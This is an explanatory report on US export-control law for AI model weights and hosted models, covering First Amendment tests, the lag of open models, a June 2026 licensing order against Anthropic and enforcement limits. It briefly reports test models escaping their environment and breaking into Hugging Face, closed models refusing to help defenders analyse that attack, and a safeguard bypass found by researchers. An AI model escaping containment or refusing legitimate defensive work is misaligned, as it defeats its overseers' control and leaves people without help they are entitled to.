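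Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's output is often not a message from any person. For example, ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. But the article accepts that the First Amendment could sometimes protect weights.

Weights could also count as speech and still have a function, as courts have found for code. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a program that decrypted DVDs. It held that code can be speech even if its main purpose is functional, as AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* explains. The court still upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did.

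Each view leads to a different test:

| View of weights | Test | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Functional objects | Rational basis | The rule is a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim |
| Speech and function, with a rule aimed at the function | Intermediate scrutiny | The rule serves an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and does not restrict much more speech than necessary |
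| Speech, with a rule aimed at the content | Strict scrutiny | The rule serves a compelling aim, and no less restrictive rule would work |

*Corley* and *Junger* make intermediate scrutiny the most likely test for a rule on publishing weights, though neither case decides the matter. The government can pass this test on national security grounds. It did so in January 2025, when the Supreme Court assumed that the test applied to the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American business, and upheld the law.

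The choice of control parameter could affect which legal test a court applies. A limit on training compute applies regardless of the subject of a model's output. If the limit were on how well a model explains how to make a pathogen, a developer could argue that it singles out speech by subject and so requires strict scrutiny. Foreign availability matters too, because the government would have to show that its rule reduced the danger. That would be difficult if anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model.

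Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights are speech. The *Bernstein* panel's requirements could serve as a model: a deadline, a quick appeal and a burden of proof on the government. Ordinary export licensing does not meet those requirements, because the 2018 act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual court review. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

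### From the 2024 report to the threats of 2026

BIS left open weights out of 4E091 because it knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks.

Another part of the Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended a three-step process:

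1. Collect evidence on what open and closed models can do, including audits of closed models, whose abilities are likely to appear later in open ones.
2. Compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk.
3. Act if a threshold is crossed. The options ranged from restrictions on materials that an attacker would need to a ban on releasing certain models.

NTIA also wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between when a new ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open one. Restrictions work best during that period, because nobody can fully remove an ability from circulation once an open model has it.

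The report did not specify how a restriction would work. It acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It cited the Export Administration Act, which Congress had replaced in 2018, as an example of a law that might authorize restrictions.

The Trump administration at first favored openness more strongly. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the United States should export open-weight models rather than restrict them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by covertly distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's closed models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

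These were still threats at the end of July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. An executive order in June set up voluntary testing before release but expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The control list has had no entry specifically for the weights of general-purpose models, open or closed, since BIS removed 4E091 in November.

### How far behind open models are

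Several groups measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the older closed model that a new open model matches, then comparing dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap had narrowed since 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of the gap for several kinds of ability.

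| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | About 3 months |
| May 29, 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released in January to September 2025 |
| September 23, 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
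| October 16, 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates depend on the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, assessed GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February in cybersecurity, a lag of about four months, and one from December overall, a lag of about six. Epoch AI's figures instead suggest a longer lag in cybersecurity than overall. The October estimate doesn't prove that the cybersecurity gap widened after July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

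Open models that are only a few months behind closed ones can still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its July results did not predict whether open models would match those jumps. The comparisons also usually measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer may have been using it internally for some time.

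Chinese companies made the leading open models in AISI's and CAISI's tests. Kimi K3 took the overall lead among open models when Moonshot published its weights on July 27. It scored 57 on an index of many benchmarks, about three points behind the strongest closed model, according to ComplexDiscovery. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives weights away to sell the technology around them and make foreign users dependent on it.

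The Chinese government could also restrict the supply, and in July it was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). New restrictions would not remove existing copies, but they could lengthen the lag for later models.

### What a control on release could do

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls have to work before developers publish weights, because developers lose control of them afterward. At that earlier stage, a government can restrict the chips used for training, access to closed models that a developer might distill, and the release itself.

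How much a control on release achieves depends on how far the model is ahead of the open models already available. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that matches the best closed ones at hacking. Given the gap between the best closed models and Chinese open models in October 2026, refusing permission would delay worldwide access to such abilities by about half a year. If the company's model only matched the best Chinese open model, a refusal would not keep the ability from anyone, because an equally capable model would already be public.

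With half a year's lead, software makers could use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools. When developers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce. Defenders who know that such a model is coming can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

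A license requirement could also make American developers test a model before release, when the results can still change the decision. After release, a government has no practical way to recall copies. It could order Hugging Face, the American site where Moonshot posted K3, to take the file down, but other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China, could still offer it, and people who had already downloaded it would keep it. Developers can't reliably build in protection either, because people with the weights can often train away a model's refusals.

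An American control also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing. If BIS removed the exclusion for published weights, it could claim jurisdiction over a foreign model trained on American chips, as it did in 4E091. It would then have grounds to punish Moonshot, but it could not take the weights off servers in China. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, would mainly limit what the company could buy. It would not in itself stop Americans from downloading the company's models.

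Controls that cover only American releases could therefore push users toward Chinese models. Lawfare points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two best models in June 2026. Z.ai could hardly have prepared the model in a day, so the order did not cause the release. But customers who had lost access to the closed American models could turn to an open Chinese one, though it was less capable.

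### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The argument became public in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The next day, Kratsios made the accusation against Moonshot. On July 24, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared a letter in which 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Meta, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter soon had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic did not sign.

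People who want restrictions emphasize that a mistake is permanent. A company can monitor how people use a closed model, ban dangerous users, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this with copies of an open model that others have downloaded. Safeguards on the leading open models are also often weak. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it appeared harder to hijack than some other Chinese open models.

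Most proposals on this side stop short of a ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says developers of open models should have the same duties to reduce risk as everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also seeks a middle course between fully open and fully closed models.

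Supporters of openness reply that defenders need models they control. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the leading American closed models refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. The letter's signatories also argued that open models strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Open models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was less capable.

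Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes the political argument that activists need open models to resist authoritarian governments. A dissident who runs a model at home does not have to send questions to a company that could record them or cut off access. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims and rely more on the firms that provide access to models, since these firms are often best placed to spot abuse. Relying on them would help with hosted copies of open models, but not with copies that attackers run themselves.

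Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Limits on chips and distillation could hold back the best open models without a formal ban. Moonshot denied the distillation accusation, and several researchers doubted that Fable had been public long enough before K3 was finished to allow distillation on the alleged scale, as CNN reported.

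Researchers at Stanford and Princeton suggested in 2023 that officials should ask about marginal risk, the danger an open release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools. The Hugging Face attack shows that an open model can help a defender when closed ones refuse, and the Firefox experiment shows that an open model can make attacks cheap. Neither measures how often this happens, so they only partly help officials judge marginal risk.

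Existing open models may need different treatment from the next release. Hugging Face defended itself with a model that was already public, so delaying the release of more dangerous models would not have taken that model away. But a longer delay would leave defenders who rely on open models further behind attackers with access to better closed ones. The Business Software Alliance, which had paid for the meeting behind the 1996 study of key lengths, was lobbying for looser rules again on December 2, 2026. It asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

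## Deciding whether using a hosted model is an export

People abroad can use a closed-weight model by sending prompts to the developer's servers, without getting a copy of the model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export license before making its two newest models available to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The order ended after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether such use is an export.

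### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that would use it to defend software and networks.

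Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. The requirement therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, an Indian engineer in Ohio on a work visa, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

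Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and blocking connections from abroad would still have let in foreigners living in the United States. It therefore turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an administration official who said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks, so on this account the order was meant to buy time.

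The restrictions then came off in two steps:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Selected partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations, including their foreign employees |
| July 1 | The public | Approved US organizations, with talks under way on adding more |

Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because Commerce could approve a short list of users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the June 26 letter, which listed those users in an annex and also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees.

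Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30 in return for Anthropic's promise to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

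Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's.

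According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had used the model to identify a number of software flaws and produce one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic was right, the order withheld an ability already available from a foreign source.

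Anthropic's account is more detailed, and Anthropic named the models, which gave others a way to check the result. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The government has not published evidence for its account.

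The government still had reason to worry about a more serious bypass. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A bypass that removed most of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public much of that ability. Anthropic concedes that probably no developer can rule out such a bypass.

Officials therefore need a way to decide which bypasses are serious enough to justify action. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score very low on added ability.

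Some observers suspected a political motive. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models. But on June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. This suggests officials were worried about more than one company, though only Anthropic received an order.

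### The legal grounds for the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list, so Commerce didn't need to revive 4E091.

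The section defines "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of an intelligence arm of the armed forces, so using a model to break into a network may not qualify. But BIS can also act on the risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence organization, such as Russia's GRU, so the narrow definition may not have been a serious obstacle.

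The order's geographical reach is harder to justify. The section concerns military intelligence in ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but Lutnick required a license for the whole world. Commerce could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Singapore without Anthropic knowing. That argument would support worldwide controls on almost any powerful online service. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly. Under the section, BIS must also presume that it will deny applications, and that presumption would have applied even to a British hospital asking to use Fable 5.

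The other provision was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, on emerging technologies. It allows interim controls, such as telling someone that an export needs a license, according to the text reproduced by LegalFix. That example seems to describe an "is informed" letter exactly. But the power covers technology that officials have identified under the same section, and the identification process must include a public comment period, according to the text on FindLaw. The legal dispute is over whether Commerce can impose an interim control before completing that process.

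### What counts as a release

Both provisions apply to exports, reexports and transfers, so Commerce also needed a reason to treat using a model as one of these. Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States or, for a foreign person inside the country, the release of technology or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as revealing these through inspection, speech or writing.

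Someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this use as a release of the model. The essay cites BIS's 2016 explanation that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release its technology, and that potential access is not a release either.

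BIS had also issued three advisory opinions on cloud services, which companies have relied on for years:

- **January 2009.** A company that lets customers run programs on its computers is not exporting, because it ships nothing to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) added that such a company does not have to ask about its customers' nationality. This helps explain why Anthropic had no way to sort its users in 2026.
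- **January 2011.** A cloud company can let foreign employees maintain its servers without making a deemed export of the customers' files, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Giving those employees other controlled technology could still require a license.
- **November 2014.** A foreign user who runs software on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export of software. BIS applied this even to foreign government users of certain encryption products.

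The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the case of a hosted model, but its qualification that "there may be export of technology in this context" helps the government. The bureau had classed model weights as technology, and a model's answers can also contain technical know-how.

Under the 2009 opinion, a company also needs a license for a service, even one outside the EAR, if it knows the service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS could therefore already restrict some uses of a hosted model without treating every use as an export, though the restriction depends on what the company knows about the customer.

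Commerce could also argue that access is a release because a rival can use a model's answers for distillation. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code. BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison helps only for users inside the country, since sending object code abroad is an export. For users abroad, the better argument against Commerce is that no copy of the model leaves the country.

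### Weights, answers or access

The legal case depends on what Commerce was trying to control. The table follows a distinction that Rozenshtein drew.

| Possible target | Who would need a license | How well it fits the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic, to copy the file abroad or show it to foreign employees | Well, because the file is the item |
| Certain answers | Anthropic, to give foreign users controlled know-how | Partly, because most answers contain none |
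| All use | Anthropic, to serve any foreign user | Poorly, because users never receive the model |

Lutnick's letter did not clearly settle whether using a hosted model is an export. It defined an export as the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States", according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS. Read literally, that definition covers only the weights. But the June 26 letter lifted the license requirement for organizations that wanted to use Mythos 5 and presumably never received the weights, so Commerce evidently thought that use alone had required a license.

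A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, who never have the file, but it could still have shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic whom the company needed to repair the safeguards. Mayer Brown sees a problem even with this narrower control, because the EAR defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not identify any item for which the models were required.

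Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible", mostly on grounds involving the model's weights and its dangerous answers. An answer that helps someone build hacking tools may be controlled technology in its own right. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution. The answers could fall under entry 4E001.c of the control list, which covers technology for developing intrusion software. But that entry exempts vulnerability disclosure, so the same explanation of a flaw might need a license for one user and not for another.

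The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular answers. It adds that answers nobody has requested yet give only potential access. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, while the essay could take the letter's wording into account. Both Rozenshtein and the essay doubt that using a hosted model is in itself an export. Commerce probably had good authority to control the weights, an arguable claim to control some answers, and a weak claim to control all use by foreigners.

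The essay also sees "a plausible out" for Anthropic in the exclusion for published software, since the public could use Fable 5. That argument seems weak, because nobody could get a copy of the model or pass one on. The government could instead have used Treasury sanctions, which already cover some cloud services to Russia. The essay considers them an even weaker legal basis than the EAR, partly because the emergency-powers law behind them bars restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

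### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the identification process for emerging technologies, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. They also asked who would decide when to restore access and by what criteria, and requested answers by June 26.

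At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said CAISI carried out the Commerce Department's assessments of models. Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of the safeguards, though CAISI may have reached that view only after the order.

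Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes legal case-management software, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order cancelled. It employed developers in Canada and had a contract to use Fable 5, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers and that no control-list classification covered access to a hosted model. Section 744.22 also covers unlisted items, so the second argument is not decisive. The stronger claim is that Legion's developers never received an export.

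News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by December 5, 2026. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court had little left to block. Legion could point out that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again, but courts are often reluctant to decide a dispute that has ended. The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s lost much of their purpose in the same way after the government changed its rules.

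### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by giving BIS power over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. The bill would let BIS regulate, license and punish "remote access" as it does exports, reexports and transfers. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025.

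The two bills differ in ways that matter a great deal for AI models:

| | House bill | Senate bill, as described by IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Hong Kong and Macau |
| Services | Access through any network connection | Rented infrastructure, such as servers |
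| Use of a hosted model | Probably covered | Not covered |

The House bill would not itself require a license for anyone to use a chatbot, because BIS would have to write rules first. The Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would also have to inform two committees of planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

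The supporters who spoke in the House were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Representative Bill Huizenga summarized the aim as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, told members that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's text has no such limit, so it could give BIS authority over a British company's use of an American model. No one in the debate addressed this consequence.

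IAPS wants the Senate bill to cover managed services for training models as well as bare servers. It does not oppose extending the law to finished software, including hosted models, but urges Congress to set clear limits on any such extension. Adding software services to the Senate bill would not by itself cover the most capable models, because the bill applies only to listed items and BIS delisted model weights in November.

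The House vote is often cited as evidence that BIS lacked this power in June. That is reasonable, since lawmakers said they were closing a gap, but one chamber's view of a law does not bind a court. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that at the end of July the bill was waiting for a Senate vote and might be added to the annual defense bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. In November BIS acted on rented computing power without the new law, by controlling the chips that data centers buy. That method would not work for a model hosted in the United States, because nothing needs to be shipped.

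### A letter to one company and an entry for everyone

The June order and entry 4E091 were the government's two attempts to control advanced models through export law. They worked very differently.

| | Letter of June 12, 2026 | Entry 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Sent three days after release, with about 90 minutes to comply | In force in January 2025, with about four months to comply with most of the rule |
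| Models covered | Two, by name | Closed models above a training threshold, with exclusions |
| People covered | All foreign persons | Recipients worldwide, with exceptions for companies from 19 places |
| Notice | A private letter, which the press obtained | A published rule |
| Removal | After 18 days | 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce the rule |

Because the letter named a specific model, Lutnick didn't have to choose a control parameter, such as the number of operations that makes a model dangerous, or revise it as training methods improved. But naming one product leaves out others that pose the same danger. If GPT-5.5 could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, as Anthropic found, the letter left a competitor with the same abilities on sale.

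The June letter was also much less precise than entry 4E091 about which people it restricted. Entry 4E091 let permanent employees of American and many allied companies work with controlled weights regardless of nationality. The letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own product for two weeks. BIS could have exempted allies and employees in the first letter, as it did in the second, but writing exemptions takes time.

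Even with a letter, speed depends on officials noticing a problem and deciding to act. BIS also used a letter to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, but only about 17 months after the chip's specifications became public. Letters are fast partly because they leave out people who might find mistakes. Other agencies had no formal vote on the June order, and customers such as Legion learned of it when the service stopped. BIS can also publish a rule without asking for comment first, as it did with its 2022 chip controls, but other companies can at least read a published rule.

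Mayer Brown suggests a middle course, which is to use the temporary classification that BIS applied to geospatial software in 2020. BIS could publish a technical description of the models it is concerned about, so every developer would know the rule. But BIS would still have to define which models are dangerous, and a control list entry for weights would not by itself make hosted use an export.

### The voluntary framework

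Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release and to work with officials to choose trusted early users. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

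Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models the framework covers. They reportedly finished in early August but declined to publish the result. Anthropic had already promised in June to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to assign staff and computing power to joint testing.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is an example of how the arrangement can work. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the company released the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

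The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that this amounts to licensing because the government sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model, and companies have seen what can happen if they refuse. Kessler's testimony supports the argument. When asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers don't follow the order's process.

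The administration can answer that the framework imposes no penalty and that a developer may legally decline to take part. If a developer did decline, BIS would have to rely on something like the June letter, whose legal basis is doubtful. But Anthropic shut down both models within hours of receiving that letter, so the threat can work even if a court would eventually reject it. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence of coercion, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have agreed to a limited launch without Anthropic's example.

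In some ways the framework gives developers less protection than a licensing system would. A developer can't read the criteria for approval, and the June 30 letter gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal before Commerce reimposes controls. Many critics accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for such a power, with outside assessment and safeguards against political favoritism, days before the letter arrived. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

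## Enforcing a control on files

Commerce had no trouble enforcing its June order, because Anthropic ran the servers and turned the models off itself. A license requirement for weights would be much harder to enforce against someone who ignored it. Export investigators can usually start from a shipment, a customs declaration or a buyer's premises, but copying a file may leave them with none of these.

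### A terabyte in 13 minutes

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. A data center connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send the file abroad in 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

| Connection speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
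| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 0.5 megabits a second | 6 months |

The last row is about the speed above which entry 4E091's security conditions would have required a narrow, reviewed interface for a file of this size. Slowing the outgoing data gives the company more time to notice a theft.

A company that ships a rack of AI servers generally files a declaration listing the item, its value and the recipient. The crate goes through a freight company and a port, where officers can open it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 705 detentions and 232 seizures. Federal rules don't require a declaration for an electronic transmission. A file sent this way doesn't pass through a port, and encryption hides its contents from anyone watching the network.

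Encryption also changes when the export takes place. Storing a strongly encrypted copy abroad is not an export, so the act that needs a license is giving someone there the key. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, short enough for an employee to write on a slip of paper.

### BIS's agents and budget

The head of BIS told a House committee in July that the bureau's officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). According to the testimony, BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal year 2026. The administration asked Congress for 669 positions and $301 million for the following year, and to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. It requested $450 million for the whole bureau, up from $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*).

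Individual agents are busy too. A former senior agent estimated that many might be managing 30 cases at a time and said that, with that workload, complicated cases take years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025).

In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, and all but 54 of those checks took place after delivery. An official who visits a buyer can look for a machine and read its serial number. An official checking on weights could inspect the locks, access records and network connections, but could not confirm that nobody had copied the weights. More staff would let BIS inspect more recipients but would not solve that problem.

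### Few cases about software or data

BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025. The bureau's annual report describes 63 of them, and 28 involved firearms, ammunition or gun parts. Only four descriptions mention software, data or technology:

- Yuksel Senbol gave a foreign national data related to US Air Force technology.
- Richard Shih sent software, sensors and laboratory equipment to restricted Chinese organizations.
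- Liming Li stole trade secrets and exported technology to China. The conviction was under trade-secret law.
- Cadence Design Systems, an American company, supplied chip-design hardware, software and technology to a restricted Chinese organization.

Of the 53 administrative actions that year, only the one against Cadence mentions software or technology in its description. The descriptions are short and may leave out some data transfers. The numbers could be low because few people export controlled files illegally, because BIS rarely catches them, or because prosecutors prefer other laws.

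The Cadence case shows that BIS can punish a company for exporting software. Cadence made about $45 million in exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was buying under another name. Cadence's $95 million civil penalty and $78 million criminal fine made up about 90 percent of all civil penalties and criminal fines from BIS cases that year. But the theft of a file may leave investigators only a few entries in an access log, without the invoices, contracts and emails that a software sale produces.

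### The Linwei Ding case

Prosecutors used trade-secret law against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who stole technology for training AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software of Google's AI data centers. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking model weights.

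While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to a personal computer. He was arrested in March 2024, 22 months after the uploads began.

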